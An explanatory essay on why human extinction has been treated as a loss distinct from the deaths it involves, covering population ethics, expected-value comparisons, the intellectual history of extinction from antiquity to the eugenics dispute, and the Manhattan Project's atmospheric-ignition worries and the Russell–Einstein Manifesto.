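# How the survival of humanity and its successors became a priority distinct from saving lives

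## What distinguishes the loss of a species from the loss of lives

Human extinction is the death of the last member of the human species, whether or not anything succeeds it. A disaster that caused it would combine three losses. Everyone alive at the time would die. The human lineage would end, along with the languages, sciences, institutions and unfinished work that people had built and handed down. And all the people who would have lived later would never exist. Nearly everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible, but people disagree about whether the other two losses make extinction worse than the deaths alone would, and if so by how much. The answer matters in practice because a government or donor that cares about the missing generations may fund different work from one that counts only the living.

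Before the nineteenth century, very few people in the West believed that humanity could die out, and extinction did not look like something a government might cause until there were nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, the writer Jonathan Schell, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit each treated the loss of the future as separate from the deaths. Later writers extended the concern from *Homo sapiens* to its possible successors, quantified what would be lost in a catastrophe and ranked technologies by their danger. The 2026 disputes about artificial intelligence draw on all of this work.

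### Pulling the losses apart

In a real disaster, the loss of lives and the loss of the species would happen together, so only hypothetical cases show that they are separate. If everyone alive freely chose to have no children, nobody would die early, but the human lineage would end in little more than a century. If a war killed nine people in ten and the survivors rebuilt, billions would die, but the lineage would continue and could still have a long future.

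The end of the lineage is harder to separate from the absence of future people. One way to do so draws on *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) remarks that a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans had gone. He thinks this is far from certain, and adds that the new species might lack the qualities that people have reason to value. But if it did appear, and its members lived as well as humans would have and in the same numbers, the future would contain just as many good lives, even though human languages, music and science would have stopped.

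Knutzen (2023) discusses this cultural loss at length in *Unfinished Business*. The more familiar complaint about extinction, which Knutzen labels "Opportunity Cost", concerns all the well-being that the species could have achieved. Knutzen adds the concern that some long human endeavours would be left unfinished. The main example is science. Individuals grasp very little of nature by themselves, but over many generations they have worked out a great deal, and nobody supposes that they have finished. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". Bennett denied that the happiness of merely possible people gives anyone a reason to create them. A person can therefore want humanity to continue while giving no weight to the lives that extinction would prevent.

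Even people who value the lineage may value different things about it. Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher whom Knutzen discusses, holds that people are attached to a form of life and want it to last. On Knutzen's reading, a culture that never changed again would more or less satisfy that wish, but it would not satisfy someone who cares about the unfinished work.

Whether humanity's survival matters apart from the lives of individual people is an open question. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against theorists who give humanity a value over and above the welfare of future lives. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) goes further and excludes the loss of future lives as well. It considers four possible reasons for thinking extinction wrong: millions of people would not come into existence, rational life and civilisation would disappear, existing people would suffer pain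 or death, and there would be psychological traumas. It assesses these under contractualism, a theory that judges conduct by principles no one could reasonably reject, and accepts only the last two, which are harms to people who exist.

### Catastrophes with and without survivors

An engineered pandemic that left no survivors would cause human extinction. A global catastrophe does serious damage worldwide, but humanity could recover from it, as it did from the influenza pandemic of 1918. That pandemic killed perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive, yet, as Bostrom points out, it and the two world wars scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. The graph shows how far the worst events in living memory were from threatening the species, though it doesn't measure what they did to the people who lived through them.

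An existential catastrophe is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroys most of its potential. "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase from Bostrom's work around 2002, covers humans and any intelligent descendants or creations of theirs, biological or artificial. The second half of the definition includes catastrophes that nearly everybody survives. One of Bostrom's cases is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. If the regime lasted permanently, people might live under it for millions of years, but he would still class it with extinction because they would never reach most of their potential.

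The pandemic with no survivors would also be an existential catastrophe, provided that nothing intelligent carried on in humanity's place. If intelligent successors did carry on, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that people altered themselves, generation by generation, until their descendants no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*, and that these descendants flourished. The human species would be extinct in the ordinary sense, but Bostrom writes that such a change need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He also uses the word "humanity" to include such descendants, so in his vocabulary humanity would have survived. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction can therefore hope for quite different futures.

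### Worse for whom?

How much the missing generations matter depends on whether an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. The person-affecting view holds that it cannot, because an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the intuition to Parfit's phrase "what is bad must be bad for someone". It also cites the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating happy people.

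*Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) explains the premise that connects this principle to extinction. Never existing is not worse for anyone, because a person who never exists has no level of well-being to compare with the life that he or she would have had. Under the person-affecting principle, it follows that the absence of future people does not make the outcome worse. Extinction by violence is still dreadful on this view, since it kills everybody. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, who write as utilitarians, reject the view but accept that its defenders still have a reason to lower the risk of extinction, which is to protect people alive today.

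On the impersonal view, by contrast, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person. Much of the view's appeal comes from a puzzle about choices that change who will exist. In an example of Parfit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. But the policy also changes when people conceive their children, and with whom, so the people who live in the poorer period would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the community has made none of them worse off, yet most people still feel that it chose the worse future.

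If that feeling is right, a loss can matter even if it has no victim. This does not immediately show that extinction is such a loss, because in the depletion case people still exist to live the poorer lives, while after extinction nobody does.

The total view is the simplest impersonal view, and the one behind most calculations about extinction. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, including that of people who might be created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes Parfit's 1984 version, the "Impersonal Total Principle". The sum is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. In an example from Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 100 people at level 10 are as good an outcome as 200 people at level 5, because both populations total 1,000 units. Creating a happy person therefore adds to the total just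 as helping an existing person does.

Multiplying the number of people by their average welfare also leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. A billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of 100 billion units. Two hundred billion people at level 1, with lives barely worth living, have twice that, so their world counts as better. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, and others take it as a refutation of the method.

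Not every impersonal view is a total view. On the average view, what matters is how well people live on average, so the number of later people does not matter in itself. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill think an averager should still worry about extinction, because they expect future lives to be better than past ones and so to raise the average. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only by the amount its well-being exceeds some threshold. Anyone who multiplies a probability by a number of future lives and treats the product as the value at stake is relying on the total view or something close to it.

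### A certain rescue against a small chance of saving everyone

That kind of multiplication gives an expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, even though the actual result will be either 1,000 people saved or none.

Now take two programmes that cost the same. Programme A saves one million people for certain. Programme B lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, and one ten-thousandth of 8.2 billion is 820,000. So B prevents 820,000 expected deaths among people now alive, and A beats it by 180,000. (Population figures vary a little. IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion*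 (2026) has 8.3 billion, which raises B's figure to 830,000 and leaves A ahead.)

Then bring in the people who would live later. Suppose that extinction would forgo 10^16 of them, or ten thousand trillion, which is Bostrom's estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth. One ten-thousandth of that is a trillion. B now wins by a factor of about a million. Finally, let B be ten times as effective, so that it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points:

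| Programme | Expected lives saved among people now alive | Expected later lives secured |
|---|---|---|
| A: saves one million people for certain | 1,000,000 | none counted |
| B: lowers extinction risk by 0.01 points | 820,000 | 1 trillion |
| B: lowers extinction risk by 0.1 points | 8,200,000 | 10 trillion |

With the larger effect, B saves more than eight times as many living people as A, so a person who counts only the living and a person who also counts all later lives would both choose it. If only living people count, B saves more lives than A once its effect exceeds roughly 0.012 percentage points. If 10^16 later lives also count, B saves more once its effect exceeds one hundred-millionth of a percentage point. The two people would choose differently only when B's effect is between those figures.

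The case for B depends less on the estimate of 10^16 than its size suggests. In the version with the 0.01-point effect, A leads by only 180,000 expected lives, and B closes that gap if extinction would also destroy anything else worth 1.8 billion lives, which is under a quarter of the number of people alive today. Someone who shares Bennett's attachment to the human story, and who thinks its ending worse than 1.8 billion deaths, should therefore prefer B even if they give no weight to people who do not yet exist.

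The sum for later lives depends on premises that Bostrom states: that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. A person-affecting theorist rejects the last of these and so leaves the trillion out of the sum. The comparison also assumes that options should be judged by expected value. The smaller version of B changes nothing in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and some people will prefer a million certain rescues to it, however high its expected value.

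The example also leaves out any effect A might have on the risk of extinction through what the million survivors and their societies go on to do. It treats B's effect as known, but Bostrom grants that most of the risk over the next century may lie in speculative scenarios for which no rigorous method yields a precise probability. For somebody who counts only living people, the choice between A and B depends on whether B lowers the risk by 0.01 or 0.1 percentage points, a difference nobody could measure in such scenarios.

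## How human extinction became thinkable, 1750–1945

Choosing between saving a million lives for certain and slightly reducing the risk of extinction makes sense only to someone who thinks humanity could die out and never return. Hardly anyone in Europe thought so in 1700. People expected floods, plagues and the Last Judgement, and some ancient philosophers had believed that the whole human race perished at regular intervals. But both groups assumed that humans, or whatever was valuable about them, would come back or carry on elsewhere.

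### Why no species could be lost for good

Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher born around 570 BC, inferred from fossils of sea creatures found on Malta and Paros that the Earth alternates between wet and dry periods. He thought each wet period killed every human and each dry one brought humans back, in a cycle without beginning or end. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who tells this story in Salon's *We’re all gonna die!* (2023), calls this temporary disappearance extinction in the "weak" sense. In the "strong" sense, the usual one today, the species never returns.

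Cycles like these fitted what historians call the principle of plenitude, the belief that everything that can exist does exist at some time. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan explains in *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism* how this belief ruled out permanent loss. If a species vanished for ever, something that could exist would be missing for the rest of time for no reason. Ancient philosophers thought the universe was rational throughout, so a lost species had to return. Lucretius could therefore write that humankind would perish and still hold that nature replaces whatever is lost. Aristotle thought that people had perfected and forgotten the arts and sciences infinitely many times.

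After Copernicus, people could also imagine the inhabitants of other planets taking humanity's place. Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686) described a universe full of inhabited planets. If that was right, plenty of minds would survive the destruction of the Earth. In 1781, Immanuel Kant still wrote that he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited.

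This rested on a belief that the universe is morally ordered. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* summarises Moynihan's view that people had not yet separated ethics from physics: a universe empty of minds seemed morally unreasonable, and they took that as a reason to think it physically impossible. In Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* (1733), whatever happens is just, and God looks on with an equal eye as "now a bubble burst, and now a world".

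Christianity predicted that the world would end for a purpose. The Last Judgement would reward the righteous and punish the wicked, and all of them would go on existing. Torres adds that believers could infer from the immortality of the soul that humanity is immortal, since each human being is immortal and humanity is all human beings together. By contrast, a comet that killed everyone would not reward or punish anyone, and the rest of the universe would carry on as before.

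Some medieval theologians had loosened these assumptions without meaning to. To show that God could have made the world differently, they began to ask what was logically possible, even if no one had ever seen it. William of Ockham and others could describe a world without human minds, though they did not believe God would ever make one.

### Fossils, population counts and comets

For a long time naturalists explained away the evidence that species had disappeared. Some took fossils for minerals that happened to resemble animals. The English naturalist John Ray saw that many fossils matched no known creature, and suggested that the creatures that left them were still living in unexplored regions. As explorers covered more of the world, this became harder to believe, especially of large animals.

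The French anatomist Georges Cuvier made the decisive case for extinction in the 1790s. He compared the jaws and teeth of mammoths with those of living elephants and concluded that the mammoth was a separate species. It had to be extinct, since such a large animal could hardly have gone unnoticed. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species, according to *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020). He thought that great catastrophes had destroyed them and that "the thread of operations is broken", meaning that the causes now at work could not have produced the earlier world.

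Cuvier had shown that species die out, but not that extinction is permanent. The geologist Charles Lyell suggested in 1830 that if the old climate returned, the iguanodon might reappear in the woods. Pierre-Simon Laplace expected civilisation to arise again after a comet had wrecked it. Baron d'Holbach had taken the modern position in the 1770s, writing that humans were unique to the Earth and would disappear irreversibly with it, but the biology to support him came much later. In the 1890s, Louis Dollo proposed that a lineage never returns exactly to an earlier form, even if the earlier conditions return. There was also a human example by then, since William King had argued in 1863 that the bones from the Neander valley belonged to an extinct species of the genus *Homo*.

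The Earth itself began to seem temporary. In *Histoire naturelle, générale et particulière*, Buffon compared the naturalist to a historian who must search "les archives du monde" (the archives of the world) and dig up its monuments. He also heated metal spheres, timed how long they took to cool, and scaled the result up to the size of the planet. He calculated that the Earth would be too cold for life in about 93,000 years. His estimate of when life on Earth would end was badly wrong, but it was based on an experiment and not on the Last Judgement.

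Demography let writers treat humanity as a single quantity that could fall to zero. In Montesquieu's *Persian Letters* (1721), a character calculates that the world is losing people so fast that it will be a desert in ten centuries. World population was growing, but his mistake depended on a new idea, that the species might die out gradually from too few births, without a flood or fire.

Probability theory gave people a way to reason about disasters nobody had witnessed. In 1773, the astronomer Lalande worked out the chance that a comet crossing the Earth's orbit would hit the planet. Laplace noted in 1796 that the chance was small but would accumulate. If the risk in one century is *p*, the risk over *n* centuries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the risk were, say, one in 10,000 per century, the probability of a collision within a million years would be about 63 per cent. Thomas Bayes's essay of 1763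 gave a rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in, which later writers applied to unprecedented events. The rule doesn't supply the starting probability, which is hard to estimate for a catastrophe with no precedent.

### What the first writers thought would be lost

The Marquis de Sade is the earliest writer Moynihan has found who called the total extinction of humanity desirable. In *Philosophy in the Bedroom* (1795), a speaker mocks humans for proudly thinking that everything exists for them. If they all died, he says, it would turn out "that nothing in Nature had changed". Another passage says that Buffon had already counted several lost species, and that their loss had not disturbed nature. Sade was arguing against the French authorities, who wanted more births and condemned sex that could not produce them. He reasoned that if nature has no need of humans, people do it no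 wrong by failing to reproduce.

*Juliette*, a few years later, goes beyond the idea that nature is indifferent to our extinction. In it, propagating the species becomes "the foulest of all crimes", because nature wants to destroy and extinction would serve that aim. This conflicts with the earlier idea, since a nature that would not notice our absence can hardly want it. Moynihan objects that Sade had kept the old habit of looking for moral instructions in nature and merely reversed them. Crediting Sade with any of this as a doctrine is also risky because, as *Sade est-il un philosophe des Lumières?* points out, his libertines contradict one another, and sometimes themselves within a single text.

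The Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi imagined the same indifference more gently. In one of his comic dialogues, humans have all gone and "the earth doesn't feel that there is anything missing". The rivers still flow, and the sea has not dried up even though no ships sail on it.

Novelists imagined extinction from the viewpoint of the people who would disappear. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805) was the first of these novels, but it still ends in an apocalypse that serves God's purpose. God sends Adam to persuade Omegarus, the last man able to father children, to do his duty and leave his wife so that humanity can end and the dead can rise.

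In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills nearly everyone towards the end of the twenty-first century and leaves the narrator, Lionel Verney, alone among thriving plants and animals. Moynihan regards the novel as the first proper depiction of humanity ending while the rest of life goes on. Verney grieves for the people he loved, but he also says farewell to "the giant powers of man", to navigation, science and the arts. His grief for these human achievements anticipates the arguments of Bennett and Knutzen.

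A few writers wondered whether humans could prevent their own extinction. Lord Byron, whose poem *Darkness* had described the last people dying after the sun went out, speculated that humans might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. In an 1844 story by the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky, by contrast, overpopulation and exhausted resources lead humanity to blow itself up.

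Arthur Schopenhauer gave a philosophical reason to welcome human extinction. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argued that a blind, striving will drives every living thing, and that life is mostly suffering because nothing satisfies this will for long. He thought a person who understood this would try to deny the will, beginning with complete chastity. He saw that humanity would die out if everyone practiced chastity, and did not consider this an objection.

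Eduard von Hartmann was also a pessimist, but he rejected universal chastity as a remedy. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), he argued that it would achieve nothing because the world would go on, and the force behind it would sooner or later produce humans again, or something like them. Although he thought existence a misfortune, he therefore wanted humanity to survive and advance until it could end the striving of the entire universe. His reasoning depended on the old belief that a lost species comes back. Modern anti-natalists, who think it wrong to have children, don't rely on this metaphysics.

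Henry Sidgwick considered the same case, in which everyone stops having children, and reached the opposite verdict. In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907; first published 1874), he wrote that a universal refusal to propagate the species "would be the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes the book as in many ways the culmination of classical utilitarianism.

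The sentence appears in a discussion of Kant's claim that an action is right only if one could will everyone to act on the same principle. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, so Kant's test seems to make a criminal of each person who stays single. Sidgwick answers that an individual may choose celibacy because he knows that most people won't. Sexual desire will keep the population up, and he remarks that it tends to do so to excess. He expects his readers to share the premise that universal celibacy would be terrible, and he does not argue for it there.

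Sidgwick's theory does supply an argument, though, because he had adopted what is now called the total view in an earlier chapter. Universal celibacy kills nobody, so it can be the greatest of crimes only because of the happiness it would prevent. The passage is therefore an early case of a philosopher condemning human extinction for a reason other than the deaths involved, although he did not develop the point.

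Sidgwick also made his verdict that universal celibacy would be a crime conditional on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. He needed this condition because, as he explains elsewhere in the book, utilitarians count every being that can feel pleasure and pain. If animals would gain more happiness from our absence than we would lose, universal celibacy would not be a crime on his theory, and might even be a duty.

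Sidgwick's sentence about the greatest of crimes concerns only a refusal to have children. Hear This Idea attributes to him the broader conclusion that failing to prevent human extinction would be the greatest of crimes, and his principle may well extend that far. Sidgwick also thought morality involved more than survival. Leslie Stephen had proposed the preservation of society as the test of right conduct, and Sidgwick replied that people should not be content with a secure existence but should try to make it "more desirable".

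### Long futures and altered descendants

The longer humanity could otherwise last, the more happiness its extinction would prevent. In the 1850s, physicists seemed to have found a limit to that time. The second law of thermodynamics implied that the Sun would burn out and the universe would run down to a uniform, lifeless state, which they expected within tens of millions of years. Bertrand Russell later lamented that the achievements of human genius must perish in "the vast death of the solar system".

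In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller finds that humanity has split into two species, the feeble Eloi and the underground Morlocks who eat them, and then travels on to a dying Earth. Darwin had shown that species change, but his theory did not guarantee that humanity's descendants would be an improvement. Wells also argued in an essay, "The Extinction of Man", that because of humanity's egotism, "the bare idea of its extinction seems incredible".

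Wells had made fun of the old confidence in a purposeful universe, yet he shared it in his 1902 lecture *The Discovery of the Future*. He went through the ways in which humanity might end and admitted that he could not rule them out, but said that he did not believe in them. He had faith in "the greatness of human destiny" and looked forward to descendants who would reach out among the stars.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out much of the theory of rockets, treated the death of the Sun as a practical problem. Moynihan credits him and the philosopher Nikolai Fedorov with seeing in the 1890s that humanity could survive in the long term only by leaving the Earth. In 1895, Tsiolkovsky imagined a shell around the Sun that would capture all its energy. A species able to build such a shell could have a far larger future than one confined to a planet, so its early extinction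 would be a far greater loss.

Two British scientists put these ideas together around 1930. One of them, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, warned that if civilisation collapsed, the survivors might never build an advanced one again. In that case, the collapse would be an existential catastrophe even though people survived it. Haldane's earlier "The Last Judgment" (1927) describes the end of life on Earth from the viewpoint of an altered human race that has settled Venus.

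In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined future people living in hollow globes in space, some of whom would give up their bodies and continue as brains in mechanical casings. He thought humanity might divide, with the altered branch leaving the Earth to the unaltered one and perhaps keeping the planet as a sort of zoo. Machine intelligence later raised the same question of whether such a successor would count as humanity's survival.

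Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows a succession of eighteen human species over some two billion years. *Homo sapiens* is the first and disappears early on. Later species equal or surpass it, so readers are not meant to think that everything worthwhile went with it. The irreparable loss comes at the end, when the last species faces destruction on Neptune and tries to scatter the seeds of new life through space.

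### The historians' dispute

In *The intellectual discovery of human extinction*, Moynihan (2019) argues that geology, demography and the mathematics of risk made extinction conceivable in the eighteenth century. He argues that people also had to accept that the universe has no justice or value of its own, and so values last only if someone looks after them. He gives Kant much of the credit for this and regards present-day research on extinction as a continuation of the Enlightenment.

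Moynihan's evidence is a long series of texts, in which he looks for the first person to state each idea. These texts are better evidence of when an idea became available to educated people than of how many believed it. Kant's role is also less simple than Moynihan's account suggests, because the *Critique of Pure Reason*, his prime example of a warning against reading our moral wishes into nature, is also where Kant made his bet on inhabited planets.

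Torres dates the turning point to the middle of the nineteenth century. In Salon, Torres argues that people had to stop believing that extinction was impossible and also needed a credible way for it to happen. The decline of Christianity among the educated removed the belief, and the second law of thermodynamics provided the credible way. Torres gives little weight to earlier stories about comets and sunspots, since few people took them seriously. Torres counts four ruptures, three of them after 1945.

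Moynihan and Torres are partly dating different things. Moynihan records when someone first thought that humanity could go extinct, while Torres asks when a large public had good reason to fear it. Buffon's theory of a cooling Earth is hard to reconcile with Torres's account, because it offered a physical mechanism for extinction some seventy years before the second law of thermodynamics. But Laplace and Lyell were confident that lost things would return, which makes it difficult to argue that the eighteenth century settled the matter.

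Moynihan and Torres also disagree about the purpose of the history. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) has two parts: "Existential Moods", on how people have thought extinction might happen, and "Existential Ethics", on whether it would be bad. Because the two histories are separate, a reader can accept that extinction is possible without accepting Moynihan's view of the moral implications. Torres is also much harsher than Moynihan about the people who study extinction today, and has written that Bostrom's philosophy "contains all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe".

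In *Elites Against Extinction*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Tyler Harper (2021) calls that charge hyperbolic but makes a serious complaint about Moynihan's book *X-Risk*. He finds it full of techno-optimism and reports that the word "eugenics" never appears in its 424 pages. Moynihan had told Hear This Idea that he looked for examples of clear progress in the history of ideas to counter historians who use the past to discredit the present. A historian with that aim may well leave out the less creditable parts of the story.

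Harper's evidence comes mostly from British writers between the wars. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) imagined growing embryos outside the womb and claimed that without it civilisation would have collapsed because of the "greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Julian Huxley told the Eugenics Society in 1936 that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself. In a 1931 radio talk, Stapledon praised the remaking of the species and warned that some accident might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man". Harper grants that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley opposed the Nazis.

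These quotations show that Moynihan left out something important about the writers he admires, but they don't show that the fear of extinction grew out of eugenics. Harper dates the eugenics movement from Francis Galton's book of 1883, 57 years after Shelley published *The Last Man*. Several other writers Harper cites, such as the statistician Ronald Fisher, were worried about the decay of civilisations rather than the extinction of the species. Eugenics is most strongly linked to the hope of better descendants, because when Haldane and Huxley wrote about taking charge of human evolution, they had in mind decisions about which people should have children.

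## Nuclear weapons turn extinction into a choice, 1945–1979

Haldane, Wells and Stapledon described ways humanity might end, but they had no means of causing any of them. In 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air, and the group had to consider whether their work could end humanity.

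### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Teller worried that the bomb would make the surrounding air, which is mostly nitrogen, so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, and that the energy they released would heat the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too. The reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everything on the Earth's surface. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks this was the first catastrophe of its kind that anyone seriously investigated. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, classes it as a potential existential risk.

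J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. They met at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan and concluded that only further experiments could rule the danger out, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Hans Bethe, another of the Berkeley group, had meanwhile worked through the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). The Germans had a similar worry. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" to hear that the Earth might become a glowing star.

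The best-known version of the calculation is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Trinity. They compared two rates. The first is the rate at which fusion heats the air. For each nitrogen nucleus it is ½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × 17.7 MeV, averaged over the speeds of the nuclei. Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and *σ* is the cross section, or the effective size of the target that one presents to the other. The last figure is the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy that physicists use for single particles.)

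The second is the rate at which the air loses energy. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other charged particles. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the rate of loss divided by the rate of production the "safety factor". The reaction can spread only if this ratio falls below 1.

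Nobody had measured the cross section, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV and, in their most pessimistic version, that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

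The margin of 1.6 applied only to air hotter than any bomb could have made it. The fusion products travel up to 57 metres through air before they give up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with a radius of at least that distance. According to the report, this would take the complete fission of roughly a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and a fission bomb would put at most one per cent of its energy into heating the air in the required way. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger ball of hot air, X-rays would also carry off extra energy as they bounced off fast electrons, a process related to Compton scattering. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore thought a chain reaction in air impossible even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than any then planned.

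The three physicists still ended by mentioning a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator to measure the cross sections. Wiescher and Langanke report that the experimenters were not told why anyone wanted the data, and that fusion proved less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

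### Compton's three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. In her account, he had decided to abandon the bomb if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent and Nautilus both give this figure, but Horgan gives "one in three million", probably by mistake.

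No such number appears in the 1946 report, and no one could derive one from it, because a safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies and does not translate into odds. In the 1970s, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. But in 2000, he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck, but this is weak evidence, since Compton died in 1962. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave no number and set a stricter standard, writing that no one must ever make the bombs unless the physicists firmly concluded that they could not explode the air or the sea.

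Suppose Compton did set the threshold Buck reported, a three-in-a-million risk of extinction. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. The Second World War killed well over 20,000 people on an average day. If only living people count, and we leave aside those the bomb itself killed, shortening such a war by one day would have justified the risk.

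Counting later generations greatly changes the sum. In a deliberately crude estimate, Kent assumes that 10 billion people at a time, each living for a century, will inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That gives 10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2, or 10^17 lives.

| Reported threshold | Expected deaths among people alive in 1945 | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a million | 6,900 | 300 billion |
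| One in three million | 770 | 33 billion |

In the first row, the expected loss of future lives is about 130 times the number of people then alive. To bring it down to 6,900, Compton would have had to insist on odds of about one in 14 trillion. It hardly matters which version of his figure is right, because the two versions differ by a factor of nine, while counting future lives raises the expected loss by a factor of more than 40 million.

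In Buck's account, however, Compton compared extinction with Nazi rule rather than weighing the risk against lives saved. She quotes him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Taken literally, this rules out any risk, but a threshold above zero implies a limit to how much worse extinction is than Nazi rule. If the bomb project lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by, say, 10 percentage points, then a person who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of extinction is treating extinction as about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule (0.1 divided by 0.000003). Compton is not known to have worked this out, and he might not have endorsed it.

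The physicists might also have made a mistake. In 1954, the designers of a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as inert. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone.

### The species as the thing at stake

The Bikini test persuaded Bertrand Russell that a nuclear war might kill people everywhere. He wrote *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which he and ten scientists signed and which Albert Einstein endorsed shortly before his death (National WWII Museum, *Standing against "Universal Death"*). The manifesto addressed its readers as members of a biological species "whose disappearance none of us can desire" (Russell and Einstein, 1955). One signatory, the physicist Percy Bridgman, had warned in 1946 that an underwater test might set off fusion in the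 sea.

Russell and Einstein called the destruction of London, New York and Moscow one of the "minor disasters" of a nuclear war, since the world might recover in a few centuries. They were more afraid that bombs 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could spread radioactive dust over the whole planet and kill most people slowly. They gave no odds, reporting only that the experts they had consulted thought this was possible and that those who knew most were the gloomiest.

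The Russell–Einstein Manifesto distinguishes clearly enough between a war that humanity survives and one that it does not, but it treats the difference as important mostly because of the deaths. Russell and Einstein complained that "mankind" is vague and abstract, and wanted people to realise that the danger was to "themselves and their children and their grandchildren". They referred to something else that would be lost only near the end, when they wrote that people could still choose "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom". They wanted to abolish war altogether, because each side would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as fighting broke out, whatever it had promised in peacetime.

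In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of Man, 1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that the bomb had changed what it means to be mortal. People used to know that each of them would die, and now had to learn that humanity as a whole could be killed. In the past, the dead left behind others who remembered them and carried on. In a set of theses published in English in 1962, Anders described generations as neighbours and warned that if we set fire to our own house, the flames will reach the unbuilt houses of people not yet born. He thought our ancestors would suffer too, by dying a second time when nobody was left to remember them.

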